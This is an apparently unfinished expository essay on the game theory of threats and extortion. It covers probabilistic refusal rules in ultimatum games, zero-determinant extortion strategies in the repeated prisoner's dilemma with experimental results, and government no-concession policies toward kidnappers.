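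Random refusals could do more against bluffs. When a demand is met, nobody finds out whether the outsider would have done the harm. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* points out that trading on an option nobody carries out has no financial consequences. A bluffer could therefore make its threat look believable by selling bets on refusal at a low price, and would owe nothing if the demand were met. A random refusal would make the bluffer pay out on those bets and would show everyone that it had not carried out its threat. But if a fair coin settled 5 per cent of decisions, only one demand in forty would be refused at random, so a bluffer could succeed many times before being caught.

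A target that randomises all kinds of decisions wastes most of its random refusals on proposals that nobody has backed with a threat. It could instead randomise only when threatened, refusing slightly more than four times in five. A threatener that always carries out its threat would then lose on average, so it would stay away, and the target would make its other decisions as well as before. If some threats arrived anyway, the target would average about 94.4 on each, slightly more than the 94 it would get by always refusing. But the target would have to recognise when it was being threatened, and stick to the random result even when conceding looked better.

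## Ultimatum games and accepting unfair demands with a set probability

A target that randomises only when threatened needs to know how often it can safely give in. The best-developed answer comes from the ultimatum game, which two strangers play once to divide a sum of money, say $10. The proposer suggests a split, and the responder accepts or refuses it. If she refuses, both get nothing.

### Why a responder who takes anything gets almost nothing

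A responder who compares only the options in front of her accepts any positive offer, because $1 is better than nothing. A proposer who knows this offers $1 of the $10 and keeps $9. If he knew she would refuse anything below $5, he would do best to offer $5. Her willingness to accept $1 therefore leaves her $4 worse off, even though accepting is the better choice once he has made the offer.

Game theory alone does not settle how the two will divide the money. Güth and Kocher (2013) explain in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* that any split can be an equilibrium. For example, if the responder plans to refuse anything below $7 and the proposer offers exactly $7, neither can gain by changing plans alone. Theorists usually narrow the possibilities by discarding plans that the responder would regret carrying out. Refusing even $1 would cost her $1, so they discard her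 plan to refuse low offers, and the only remaining prediction is that the proposer offers next to nothing. A policy of refusing to give in to threats has the same weakness, because carrying it out can leave the target worse off than giving in.

### What people accept

The economist Werner Güth began planning the first study of the ultimatum game in September 1977, when he obtained 1,000 German marks for experiments. He published it with Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze in 1982. Pairs of players divided 4 to 10 marks. According to Falk's lecture slides, *Bargaining experiments*, the 21 proposers offered 37 per cent on average, and seven offered half. When they played again a week later, the average fell to 32 per cent and only two offered half. Responders refused five of these 21 offers, although all but one of the offers were above 1 mark.

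Later experiments produced similar results. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) combined 75 results from 37 papers and found that proposers offered 40.4 per cent on average and responders refused 16.2 per cent of offers. Güth and Kocher add that acceptance falls quickly towards zero for offers below 20 per cent. Given how often responders refuse, a proposer earns most by offering between 40 and 50 per cent.

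Fear of refusal seems to explain much of this generosity. Falk describes an experiment by Gary Bolton and Rami Zwick in which a responder who refused lost her own share but the proposer kept his. By the last five rounds, every proposer was making the selfish offer that standard theory predicts.

It is less clear whether people would still refuse when refusing costs them a lot. Cameron (1995), in *Raising the Stakes in the Ultimatum Game*, let Indonesian participants divide up to three times what the average participant spent in a month, and found them just as willing to refuse an offer of a given percentage as when the stakes were low. But proposers in such experiments rarely make low offers, so researchers rarely see whether responders would refuse them. Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011), in *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, designed an experiment in villages in north-east India to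 produce more low offers, with stakes from 20 to 20,000 rupees. Refusals became rarer as the stakes rose. The blog summary *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015) reports one refusal in 24 at the highest stakes.

The Indian result is the more informative of the two because it includes the low offers that matter. It suggests that a proposer with enough money to divide can offer a small share and expect most responders to take it, even though they dislike unfairness. A threatener may likewise be able to get an unfair demand accepted by threatening enough harm.

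### Refusing just often enough

A responder can accept low offers some of the time instead of always accepting or always refusing them. In *Ultimatum Game*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016) suggested that she accept an unfair offer just rarely enough that the proposer does not gain by making it. He later put the rule in a web novel, where children learn it by dividing sweets.

Suppose she thinks $5 each is fair. If the proposer demands $6, she accepts with a probability just under 5/6, so he averages just under $5. If he demands $9, she accepts with a probability just under 5/9, and again he averages just under $5. Yudkowsky gives the acceptance probability for an offer of q dollars below $5 as

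p = (5 / (10 − q))^1.01

Without the exponent, the proposer would average exactly $5 whatever he demanded. With it, he averages about $4.99 if he demands $6 and $4.97 if he demands $9, so he always does slightly better by being fair.

Yudkowsky compares this with one set of experimental results. The last two columns below show the most that his rule allows.

| Offer | People accept | Proposer's average | Limit under the rule | Responder's average at the limit |
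|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 96% | $4.80 | 100% | $5.00 |
| $4 | 79% | $4.74 | 83% | $3.33 |
| $3 | 45% | $3.15 | 71% | $2.14 |
| $2 | 27% | $2.16 | 63% | $1.25 |
| $1 | 20% | $1.80 | 56% | $0.56 |

People punish low offers more severely than they need to. One group was an exception. Its members had scored well on the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures how well people resist tempting wrong answers. They accepted $4 about 92 per cent of the time, which is above the limit, so a proposer facing them would average $5.52 by keeping $6.

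The rule most clearly improves on flat refusal when an unfair offer is an honest mistake. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a car is worth $5,000 to its only seller and $8,000 to its only buyer, so a sale creates $3,000 of value. Suppose the seller thinks $6,500 is the fair price, and the buyer sincerely thinks it is $6,200. If she refuses everything below $6,500, there is no sale and the $3,000 is lost. Under the rule, she accepts $6,200 about five times in six. If they disagree by only a few dollars, she almost always accepts.

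Some sales still fail, and Yudkowsky thinks this is hard to avoid. He was responding to Stuart Armstrong's proof that no bargaining solution can both avoid all waste and give people no reason to misrepresent what they want. The rule is meant to waste as little as possible while keeping the proposer honest.

*Probabilistic Negotiation* gives a first-hand account of trying the idea before a performance review. The writer, who worked in risk analysis at a financial technology company, told his boss that he would certainly stay if he got the top rating. He would stay with a probability of 90 per cent after an average rating, 70 per cent after a below-average rating and 50 per cent if the company put him on an improvement plan. He got an average rating, rolled a ten-sided die, and stayed. His boss did not see the roll. The analyst had offered to fix the random number beforehand in coded form so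 that he could not change it later, but his boss thought this unnecessary. Such trust is unusual, and a reader warned that in most workplaces this kind of announcement could permanently damage an employee's reputation.

### From unfair splits to threats

Supporters of the rule also apply it to threats. Let g be what the threatener gets if the target concedes, l what it gets if the target refuses and it carries out the harm, and b what it would get by behaving fairly. The target should concede with a probability below

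(b − l) / (g − l)

In the ultimatum game, a proposer who demands $9 has g = 9, l = 0 and b = 5, so the threshold is 5/9. In the 100/96/94 model, g = 4, l = −1 and b = 0, so the threshold is 1/5, as in the first section.

If everyone who might make a threat knows the target's policy and responds to it, nobody makes one, and the target does no better than it would by always refusing. The results of the two policies differ when a threatener has already committed to carrying out its threat or has misjudged the target.

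The game of chicken is an extreme example. Two drivers head towards each other, and each loses 100 if neither swerves. If only one swerves, he loses 1 and the other gains 5. Tossing a coin to decide who swerves would give each an average of 2, which we can treat as the fair payoff. A driver who faces someone committed to going straight can swerve with a probability just under 102/105, or about 97 per cent.

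| Binding demand | Limit on conceding | Always refuse | Follow the rule | Always concede |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum game, proposer keeps $9 | 56% | 0 | 0.56 | 1 |
| 100/96/94 model | 20% | 94 | 94.4 | 96 |
| Same, but the threatener would lose 10 | 71% | 94 | 95.4 | 96 |
| Same, and the harm to the target is 60 | 71% | 40 | 80 | 96 |
| Chicken | 97% | −100 | about −4 | −1 |

The last three columns give the target's average result after a demand arrives. The rule hardly improves on always refusing in the original model, and helps most when carrying out the threat would do great harm to both sides. A small chance of refusal is enough to deter a threatener that would lose a great deal, so the target can concede the rest of the time.

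This gives the threatener a reason to exaggerate its own losses. Suppose it would lose only 1 by carrying out the threat but convinces the target that it would lose 10. The target then concedes about 71 per cent of the time, and the threatener gains almost 2.6 on average.

A target that knows nothing about the threatener's payoffs should therefore always refuse, as supporters of the rule recommend. With partial information, it can use the lowest limit that seems plausible. For example, if the threatener might gain as much as 9 and would lose at least 1, the target should concede less than one time in ten. If the threatener might lose nothing, any chance of conceding is unsafe, so the target should always refuse.

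### Threateners who ignore the policy

A threatener can also commit itself to ignoring the target's policy. The target wants a fixed policy because outsiders will adapt to it, and the threatener can want a fixed policy of threatening for the same reason. Yudkowsky acknowledges that when two agents can each work out how the other will decide, neither has an obvious way to commit "logically first", and that nobody has derived his solution from a formal theory.

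A reader of *Probabilistic Negotiation* imagines a proposer who says he chose his offer before he knew whom he would be playing. The responder's announced probabilities of accepting unfair offers come too late to influence that offer, just as a refusal policy comes too late to influence a threatener who is already committed.

Supporters reply that it should not matter when the proposer committed himself. If responders treat a $1 offer the same whether or not he has committed to it, he gains nothing by committing, so a sensible proposer would not. This is a good reply if he expects to meet such responders, but a weaker one if he expects to meet many people who accept anything.

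Setting the probability just below the limit makes the target particularly vulnerable to this kind of threatener. In the 100/96/94 model, suppose that one target in ten always concedes and the rest follow the rule, conceding with probability just under 1/5. A threatener that cannot tell them apart roughly breaks even against the rule-followers and gains 4 from each target that always concedes, for an average gain of about 0.4 per threat. If the other nine always refused, it would lose 0.5 per threat on average and would not make threats. The rule-followers could also deter it by conceding only one time in ten.

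Yudkowsky makes a similar point about the ultimatum game. If most responders accept $3 out of $10 70 per cent of the time, a proposer who offers them $3 averages $4.90, less than the $5 he would get from an even split. But if more than one responder in fourteen accepts $3 90 per cent of the time, he should offer $3 to everyone. This may explain why people in experiments refuse low offers more often than the rule requires.

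Targets might break the deadlock by all adopting the same policy, so that a threatener that ignored it would lose against every target. But a threatener can often choose when to begin, and can look for a target that has not yet committed. Neither advantage is decisive in general. The claim that rational agents would never threaten someone who follows the rule therefore depends on the assumption that the threatener will be the one to adapt.

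The objection also raises the question of which side is making the threat. A responder who says she will refuse anything below $5 is promising to hurt both players unless the proposer does as she asks. She could also use probabilities to demand more than half. Another reader of *Probabilistic Negotiation* suggests accepting with a probability equal to the square of the share offered. The proposer's best reply is then to offer two thirds of the money, which earns him about $1.48 on average.

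Yudkowsky suggests that the proposer defend himself in the same way as the responder. If the responder accepts only $9 or more, the proposer can offer $9 half the time and $1 otherwise, so she averages $4.50, less than she would get from a fair split. Both players can protect what they think is their fair share, but they can't determine that share from the mathematics.

### Disputed fairness

Payoffs alone cannot determine what is fair. If two people are dividing apples, one can claim that each apple gives him twice as much satisfaction as it gives the other, and his choices in the game cannot prove him wrong. They need another standard, such as equal shares or greater need.

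Güth and Kocher describe an experiment in which Güth and Reinhard Tietz auctioned the roles of proposer and responder. Hardly anybody split the money equally, though an equal split seems natural when an experimenter simply gives two strangers $10. Proposers paid about twice as much for their role as responders did, and typically offered about a third of the money.

Customs also differ between societies. In a comparison that Falk reports, the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon offered 26 per cent on average, and responders refused only one offer in 21. In Lamalera, Indonesia, the average offer was 58 per cent. A responder who followed the rule and considered half fair would accept the average Machiguenga offer about two times in three, so about one deal in three would fail even though neither person was trying to exploit the other.

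That is still better than losing every such deal, as they would under flat refusal. But in a negotiation over many issues, the two sides' ideas of a fair bargain may be much further apart, and the rule could then be almost as wasteful as never giving in. They could reduce the waste by adjusting their ideas of fairness after each refusal, but a proposer who expects the responder to adjust has a reason to keep making unfair offers until she does.

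### Second offers

In the basic game, a refusal ends the bargaining, but proposers outside the laboratory can usually make another offer. Suppose the responder accepts a 9:1 split half the time, which is below the limit of 5/9. The proposer offers it and, if she refuses, offers 5:5. He gets $9 half the time and $5 the other half, an average of $7, so her rule makes it more profitable for him to open with the unfair offer than to offer 5:5 at once. She averages $3.

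The calculation is wrong because it assumes that he gets nothing after a refusal. If he can always get $5 after a refusal, any chance that she accepts his first offer raises his average above $5. She can't prevent this by refusing all later offers below $5, because his second offer is fair. To bring his average below $5, she would also have to refuse the fair offer more than four times in five.

A better reply is to use probabilities only for a final offer. The responder refuses every unfair opening offer, explains why, and makes counteroffers until the proposer will not improve the offer. She then chooses at random, with the set probability of accepting, and the negotiation ends if the result is a refusal. This works if both sides can recognise a final offer and she can keep her promise not to resume.

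A buyer may come back with a higher offer because another purchase fell through or because he has learned that the car is worth more. If the seller keeps that promise and refuses to talk to him, both lose a good deal. If she accepts, other buyers may pretend to have had second thoughts. Supporters have not produced a general strategy for reopening negotiations with buyers who have honest reasons without also rewarding those who are being tactical.

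Delay can make the problem less serious. Güth and Kocher describe a two-round experiment by Ken Binmore and colleagues in which three quarters of the money disappeared if the first round ended without agreement. If $10 shrinks to $2.50 and the players then split it equally, the proposer gets only $1.25 after a refusal. The responder can then accept a first-round demand for $9 up to 48 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent if a refusal ends the game. People seem willing to lose money by refusing. In another bargaining experiment that Falk reports, responders rejected 16 per cent of first offers, and 81 per cent of those who rejected an offer then asked for less money than they had turned down.

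### Messengers and machines

A threatener can avoid negotiating by sending someone who has no authority to change the terms. Companies do something similar with customer service staff who can apologise but cannot give refunds. Refusing cannot make the messenger change the terms, so conceding may seem better.

Yudkowsky would apply the rule anyway, as long as somebody designed the messenger to make the demand. In the ultimatum game, a proposer who faces a robot that refuses anything below $9 should offer $9 at most 55 per cent of the time, because a higher rate would give people good reason to build such robots. He would not apply the rule to nature. A farmer, for example, should not reject a harvest because the field yielded an "unfair" amount of grain.

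The rule can therefore still deter the person who chose the messenger's instructions, if that person chose them because of how targets would respond.

People seem to make a similar distinction. Yudkowsky cites an experiment by Armin Falk and colleagues in which responders were much more likely to accept $2 when the proposer could not have offered more. If they had cared only about the final split, the proposer's options would have made no difference.

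A threatener can exploit the distinction between threats and warnings by hiding its part in the demand, for example by setting up a company that is bound to close a factory unless it gets a subsidy. Conceding with a set probability reduces the harm when the target mistakes a warning for a threat, but it does not help the target tell the two apart.

### Making refusals less harmful

Any policy that includes refusals will sometimes lead to harm, because some threateners make mistakes or commit themselves too early. Vincent Conitzer and Caspar Oesterheld have studied ways to reduce that harm. In their setting, two people delegate a game to representatives, such as AI systems, and cannot be sure how those representatives will play.

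Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Oesterheld and Conitzer look for "safe" Pareto improvements, which are new instructions that leave neither person worse off than before, however the representatives would have played the original game. The two people therefore don't need to agree on who would have won. But they do need to assume that the representatives will play the new game the same way as the old one if the two games have the same structure.

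In the 100/96/94 model, the target could instruct its representative to treat deleting a certain worthless file as a loss of 6. The threatener's representative then threatens to delete the file instead of doing the real damage. If the target's representative concedes, the target gets 96 and the threatener gets 4, as before. If it refuses, the threatener deletes the file and the target keeps its 100.

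The threatener must still lose 1 when it carries out the new threat, or its representative must at least act as if it did. Otherwise the threatener would have less to lose from making threats and would make more of them. The target's loss of 6 does not deter a threatener that gains nothing from the damage. For a target that follows the rule, the substitute threat raises its average result under a binding threat from 94.4 to 99.2.

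The target's representative must also concede to the substitute threat as often as it would have conceded to the real one. If it refuses more often because the file is worthless, the threatener does better by threatening real damage again. The threatener therefore needs a way to check the representative's instructions, which may be easier with a computer program than with a human negotiator.

Safe Pareto improvements do not reduce the number of concessions. A target whose representative always gives in still ends up with 96 each time, so it also needs a good refusal policy. Some threateners may also insist on real damage to frighten other targets. Deleting a worthless file would not frighten a target that had given its representative no such instructions.

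## Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

When two players interact repeatedly, one can make a demand without stating it, by rewarding some replies more than others, whereas a responder in the ultimatum game sees the demand before she replies. The standard model of repeated interaction is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which both players choose at the same time in each round whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

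In a single round, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1. Repetition makes cooperation possible because a player can punish a defection later. Tit for tat, the best-known strategy, starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. Until 2012, theorists generally assumed that no simple strategy could force the other player to accept an unfair share.

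### A strategy that takes three times the gain

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that such strategies exist. One player, the extortioner, picks a multiple, say 3, and follows a fixed set of probabilities that depend only on the previous round. Let her average payoff in a long game be s₁ and the other player's be s₂. Whatever he does, her gain above the mutual-defection payoff of 1 is three times his:

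s₁ − 1 = 3(s₂ − 1)

| Last round | Her gain above 1 | His gain above 1 | Her gain minus three times his | Chance that she cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | −4 | 11/13 (85%) |
| Only she cooperated | −1 | 4 | −13 | 1/2 (50%) |
| Only he cooperated | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 (27%) |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is 1 if she cooperated last time and 0 if she defected, plus the fourth column divided by 26. (Any divisor of 13 or more would work.) After mutual cooperation, this gives 1 − 4/26, or 11/13. Her rate of cooperation can't keep rising or falling forever, so in a long game these adjustments must average zero, which happens only if her average gain is three times his. Press and Dyson proved the result by making a certain determinant equal to zero, so they called these zero-determinant strategies.

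| How often he cooperates | How often she cooperates | His average | Her average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 64% | 1.91 | 3.73 |
| Half the time, at random | 29% | 1.52 | 2.56 |
| Never | Never, after the first few rounds | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A player who adjusts towards whatever currently scores best will therefore tend towards cooperating every time. He ends up with 1.91 a round and she gets 3.73, although mutual cooperation would give each of them 3. Press and Dyson simulated a player who improved his score in small steps against an extortioner with a multiple of 5, and he reached full cooperation in every run. They had no proof that he always would, but they did prove that he can't escape the formula by remembering more of the game or changing his strategy quickly.

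There is a limit to how much the extortioner can demand. With a multiple of 5, her best average payoff rises only to 3.94, while her opponent's falls to 1.59. As the multiple grows, hers approaches 4.33 and his approaches 1, at which point he has no reason to cooperate.

She doesn't need to know the mathematics either. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024), some computer programs took account of how their opponents learn. When they trained against programs that did not, they arrived at strategies similar to Press and Dyson's.

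### The threat behind the probabilities

The extortioner's probabilities of cooperating have the effect of a demand, though she never states one. If her partner defects while she cooperates, her chance of cooperating in the next round is 50 per cent, compared with 85 per cent if both had cooperated. Once both have defected, she will not cooperate again unless he does so first. If he stops cooperating for good, he earns about 0.91 less per round than if he always cooperated, and she earns about 2.73 less.

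If she might still change her strategy, this threat is hard to believe, because carrying it out hurts her three times as much as it hurts him. He may do well to refuse for a while in the hope that she lowers the multiple. Press and Dyson describe a partner who reasons this way as having a "theory of mind" about her, and note that the two are then playing an ultimatum game. But if she has fixed her strategy and "gone to lunch", as they put it, refusing only costs him money.

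Schelling would have recognised her absence as a commitment. Unlike his examples, though, it can work on someone who doesn't know about it. A partner who just adjusts his play to raise his own score will give in to the threat without believing or even noticing it.

The partner can commit himself too. Suppose she knows that he will always play tit for tat. His strategy keeps the two averages equal in a long game, while hers makes her gain three times his. Both conditions can hold only if neither player gains anything, so each averages 1. She could average 3 by always cooperating, so if she is the one who adapts, she will give up the extortion. *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics* (2023) identifies several classes of strategy that resist extortion and can make it backfire on the extortioner.

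### Sixty students against four programs

*Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) tested the theory on 60 biology students in Kiel and Hamburg. Each student played 60 rounds against a computer program, without knowing that it was a program or how long the game would last. The payoffs were the same as above, at ten cents a point.

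Two of the programs were extortionate, with multiples of 3 and 1.5. The other two were generous. They also gave the student a reason to cooperate, but when payoffs fell below the mutual cooperation level, the program lost more than the student did. If a student facing the strongly generous program averaged 1 cent less than the 30 cents from mutual cooperation, the program averaged 3 cents less.

| Program | Students | Program's earnings per round | Student's earnings per round |
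|---|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | 16 | 19.2 cents | 12.8 cents |
| Mild extortion | 14 | 20.8 cents | 16.5 cents |
| Mild generosity | 14 | 23.5 cents | 26.0 cents |
| Strong generosity | 16 | 23.7 cents | 28.0 cents |

The extortionate programs outscored their partners but earned less than the generous programs did. The strongly extortionate program would have made about 37 cents a round if the students had always cooperated, but students playing against extortionate programs cooperated in only 34.2 per cent of rounds, compared with 67.7 per cent for those playing against generous ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing extortionate programs never cooperated, compared with only one of the 30 facing generous programs.

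A student who cooperated ten percentage points less often with the strongly extortionate program earned 1.1 cents less per round, and the program earned 2.9 cents less. More than half of all participants said afterwards that a concern for equality had affected their decisions, which fits people's refusals of low offers in ultimatum experiments.

Some of this may not have been deliberate punishment. Students cooperated 81 per cent of the time if the other side had just cooperated and 22 per cent of the time otherwise. Since an extortionate program defects often, a student who copies its last move will cooperate with it less, whether or not he has noticed that the split is unfair. Hilbe and colleagues also considered whether 60 rounds were too few for students to learn that cooperating earned them more, but they doubted it because the generous programs were just as complicated and offered similar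 rewards for cooperating.

The experiment also could not show whether resistance works, because the programs could not respond by asking for less. Max Planck Society's *Extortioners are only temporarily successful* suggests that the same punishment would probably make a real extortioner give in.

### When people know they face a program

In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) repeated the experiment with 256 students in China, using the strongly extortionate and strongly generous programs. They told half the students that they were playing a fixed computer program, and told the other half only that they had a fixed opponent. Some games lasted about 60 rounds and others about 500.

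| | About 60 rounds | About 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Not told about the program | Generosity earned more | Generosity earned more |
| Told about the program | No clear difference | Extortion earned more |

In the long games with informed students, the extortionate program averaged 2.94 points a round and the generous one 2.26. Students cooperated about equally often with both. Against the extortionate program, they cooperated in 56 per cent of the first hundred rounds and 76 per cent of the last hundred. Over the last 60 rounds, the program averaged 3.13 points, more than a player gets from mutual cooperation. By Press and Dyson's formula, its opponents averaged only about 1.65 points a round over the whole game.

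Time alone did not produce this result, since uninformed students cooperated less with the extortionate program as the long game went on. Knowing about the program may have weakened the informed students' resistance, either because people care less about fairness when they deal with a machine or because they see no point in punishing something that can't change. The experiment does not clearly separate these explanations, because "a fixed opponent" could just mean the same person throughout. In *Extortion*, a review of the experiments, Milinski (2021) describes the results with informed players as similar to those of 2014, which overlooks the success of extortion in the long games.

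### When people extort each other

A human extortioner can back down, but may have reasons not to. Milinski describes an experiment in which students played each other, and generous strategies prevailed when both players had the same incentives. When the experimenters publicly offered one player a bonus for outscoring the other, that player often became extortionate and did not relent when the partner stopped cooperating.

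The power to replace a partner has a similar effect. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, one player dealt separately with two partners and could exchange one of them every ten rounds. Thirteen of the 29 players with this power became extortionate. They earned 27.1 cents on average, while their partners earned 16.1 cents. The other 16 players with this power averaged 22.1 cents. According to Milinski, only one player extorted in the version without replacement.

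D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, likewise found that people try to extort each other but succeed only in some games. Their attempts succeeded where extortion could be part of an equilibrium and only destroyed cooperation in the other games.

When two committed extortioners meet, each one's gain has to be three times the other's, which is possible only if both gains are zero. Both get 1, because neither will cooperate again after they have both defected. A population of only extortioners would therefore do badly, and Hilbe and colleagues note that more cooperative strategies could easily take it over.

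A zero-determinant strategy can also fix the other player's average payoff anywhere between 1 and 3, whatever he does. Press and Dyson suggest that two players who both know about these strategies can do better than extortion by agreeing to fix each other's average at 3. Neither can then gain by defecting.

### When players misread moves

These results assume that each player sees the other's moves correctly. Hao, Rong and Zhou (2014), in *Extortion under Uncertainty*, analysed games in which players sometimes mistake cooperation for defection or the reverse. Even a small chance of error rules out the strategy described above, which they call strong extortion.

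The extortioner must never cooperate after both players defect. But she sometimes mistakes her opponent's defection for cooperation, so she can be sure of this only if she never cooperates after defecting, whatever she thinks he did. The strategy also requires her to cooperate sometimes after she has defected and he has cooperated, so she can't meet both requirements.

A weaker form survives. The extortioner still gains three times as much as her partner, but above a baseline that is higher than 1 by some amount d:

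s₁ − (1 + d) = 3(s₂ − (1 + d))

If each player misreads one move in nine and the average payoffs are still 5, 3, 1 and 0, d must be at least 0.5 under Hao and colleagues' equations. When d is 0.5, a partner who always cooperates gets 2.18 and the extortioner gets 3.55. If he always defects, he gets 1.31 and she gets 0.92. Cooperation is still his best reply, but he now finishes ahead of her if he always defects.

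Outside the laboratory, players often misread each other. A customer may not know whether a supplier delivered late on purpose, and anyone who punishes every apparent defection will sometimes punish an honest mistake. As errors become more common, the extortioner has to raise the baseline further, and fewer extortionate strategies remain possible.

### Institutions as adaptive players

An institution that publishes a rule of always choosing the option with the highest current payoff is in the same position as the adaptive player. It also lacks the protection the students had, since they could resent an unfair split and stop cooperating even when that lowered their own payoff.

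Even so, the experiments do not directly test a published rule of this kind. No student announced a strategy in advance, and the programs' probabilities were not tailored to particular students. An institution might also judge a reply by its effect on later rounds, as a partner with a theory of mind would. The experiments are more relevant to an institution that publishes a fixed strategy, because such an institution can make others adapt to it. Wang and colleagues suggest that a state institution or a leading firm may act like a machine towards the people and smaller firms it deals with. Such rigidity could help the institution extort others or refuse extortion.

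Announcing a strategy is less useful against someone who ignores it. Cheng, Chen and Hong (2023), in *Zero-Determinant Strategy in Stochastic Stackelberg Asymmetric Security Game*, studied a defender who declares a strategy before an attacker chooses a target. The usual solution assumes the attacker replies optimally. If the attacker instead tends to stick to a favourite target, the defender can do better with a zero-determinant strategy. If the attacker does reply optimally, the defender may do worse with a zero-determinant strategy, but the loss is bounded.

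Each round of the student games put at most 50 cents or a few points at stake, and a player who misjudged one round could try something else in the next. An institution facing a single large threat cannot learn this way. The students also could not leave the game, and Wang and colleagues think leaving is the only way for people to avoid extortion by such a strategy. A city can sometimes find another football club, and a blockchain organisation another liquidity provider, so an outsider who demands too large a multiple may lose the relationship.

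## Government pledges not to pay kidnappers

A government whose citizen has been kidnapped cannot choose to deal with someone other than the kidnapper. It can only decide how to respond, and some governments have announced their response in advance. The United States and Britain say they will make no concessions to terrorists who take hostages. This is a deterministic refusal policy like the one that kept the target at 100 in the numerical model. Half a century of kidnappings provides some evidence of how well such a policy works.

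### How the American pledge began

In September 1969, guerrillas in Brazil kidnapped the American ambassador, and the Brazilian government released 15 prisoners to get him back. The guerrillas then took the Japanese consul general, the German ambassador and the Swiss ambassador. Brazil conceded each time, releasing 40 prisoners for the German and 70 for the Swiss. Jenkins, who began studying hostage cases for the RAND Corporation in the early 1970s, writes in the 2018 review *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* that Washington tacitly approved of such exchanges and mainly wanted the host country, not the United States, to deal with the kidnappers.

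The pledge came out of a press conference. In March 1973, the Palestinian group Black September seized diplomats in Khartoum and demanded, among other things, the release of Robert Kennedy's assassin. When a reporter asked President Nixon about this demand, he replied that the government would not give in to blackmail. The kidnappers heard the news and, within hours, murdered two Americans and a Belgian. RAND's *Why the U.S. Swaps Prisoners but Doesn't Pay Ransom* (2014) describes how Nixon's answer became general policy. Officials later defended the pledge mainly as a deterrent.

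### When a pledge deters

Lapan and Sandler (1988), in *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, asked when a government would want to commit in advance not to negotiate. *Terrorism & game theory* (Sandler and Arce, 2003) describes their model, in which the government first chooses how much to spend on security, which determines how likely a kidnapping attempt is to fail. The terrorists then decide whether to attack. The game can end with no attack, a failed attack, a concession or a refusal.

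Let f be the chance that an attempt fails and q the chance of a concession if it succeeds. Let G, R and L be the values to the terrorists of a concession, a refusal and a failed attempt. They attack if

(1 − f)(qG + (1 − q)R) + fL > 0

A pledge works by lowering q. The table uses invented values, in which the group gains 10 from a concession and loses 4 from a failed attempt.

| Chance that the attempt fails | Value of a refusal to the group | Chance of a concession that makes an attack worthwhile |
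|---|---|---|
| 20% | −1 | Above 18% |
| 50% | −1 | Above 45% |
| 80% | −1 | None is high enough |
| 50% | 5 | Any, even zero |

In the first two rows, a pledge can prevent the attack if the group believes it. In the third, security is so good that the government doesn't need a pledge. In the last, the group gains enough from publicity or martyrdom to attack even when it is certain the government will refuse. Sandler and Arce conclude that the pledge's success depends on four conditions: terrorists believe it, the government knows beforehand what refusing will cost, terrorists gain only from concessions, and security is strong enough. They doubt that any of these holds in practice.

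Governments break their word because of the second condition. A government makes its pledge before it knows who the hostage will be. Suppose conceding would do it 4 units of harm, while refusing would do anywhere from 0 to 10, with every value equally likely. If it always chooses the less harmful option, it will concede in 60 per cent of cases, enough to make an attack worthwhile in either of the first two rows. If breaking the pledge does another 3 units of harm to its reputation, it will concede in 30 per cent. That deters a group with a 50 per cent chance of failure, but not one with a 20 per cent chance.

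Kidnappers can also choose their victims. A group that can seize someone whose death would be a loss of more than 7 to the government can expect a concession, despite the average of 30 per cent. Sandler and Arce give two real examples of this time inconsistency. Israel was prepared to trade prisoners for the schoolchildren whom terrorists held at Maalot in 1974, and the Reagan administration sold arms to Iran to free Americans in Lebanon. They think that to rule out such reversals, a government would need something like a constitutional amendment or a heavy penalty for breaking the pledge. The model also suggests giving the best protection to the people whose capture would be hardest to bear, because the pledge is least believable for them.

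### Why a family pays

A government's pledge does not bind the hostage's family. In *A simple game model of kidnapping*, Selten (1976) modelled a kidnapper and a family who both know that killing the hostage would gain the kidnapper nothing. Iqbal, Masson and Abbott (2017) explain in *Kidnapping model* that the family may still pay in full because the kidnapper might act irrationally. If he demands D and the family offers C, he kills the hostage in anger with probability a(1 − C/D). This probability falls from a when the family offers nothing to zero when it meets the demand.

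The kidnapper does best to ask for the largest sum the family will pay in full:

D = (a / (1 + a)) × W / (1 − k)

Here W is the family's loss if the hostage dies, and k is the chance that the police catch the kidnapper. Suppose a is one half and W is $3 million. The kidnapper demands $1 million if there is no chance of capture, and $1.33 million if the chance is one in four. Better policing raises the ransom because the family gets its money back if the police catch him, so it will pay more. But if he asks for $2 million when the chance of capture is one in four, the family will offer only $1 million, and if he asks for more than $4 million, it will offer nothing.

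Better policing still makes kidnapping less profitable. The kidnapper keeps $1 million on average in either case, but he now also risks punishment. If capture is as bad for him as losing $2 million, his expected gain falls to $500,000 when the chance of capture is one in four, and to zero when it is one in two. Iqbal and colleagues add that the police should pursue kidnappers who kill their hostages at least as hard as those who release them, since killing could otherwise become the rational choice.

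Jenkins also concludes, from actual cases, that catching kidnappers matters more than refusing their demands. By the mid-1970s, kidnappings had declined in Brazil, where the government conceded, in Uruguay, where it refused, and in Argentina, where the government refused but companies paid. All three governments had suppressed the guerrillas, often brutally. Families in the United States routinely pay ransoms to ordinary criminals, yet such kidnappings are uncommon because the police usually catch the kidnappers.

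### Whether concessions lead to more kidnappings

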